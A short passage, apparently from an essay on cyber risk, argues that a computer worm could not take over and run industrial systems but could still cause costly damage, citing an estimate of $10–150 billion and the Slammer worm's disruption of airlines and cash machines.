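The reply is therefore a strong argument against the idea that a worm could take over and run the world's factories and power stations for its own purposes. It is a much weaker answer to the fear of damage, since breaking a system takes far less knowledge than operating it. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case data-damaging worm today would cost between $10 billion and about $150 billion. Even Slammer, which was not written to damage anything, disrupted airlines and cash machines.
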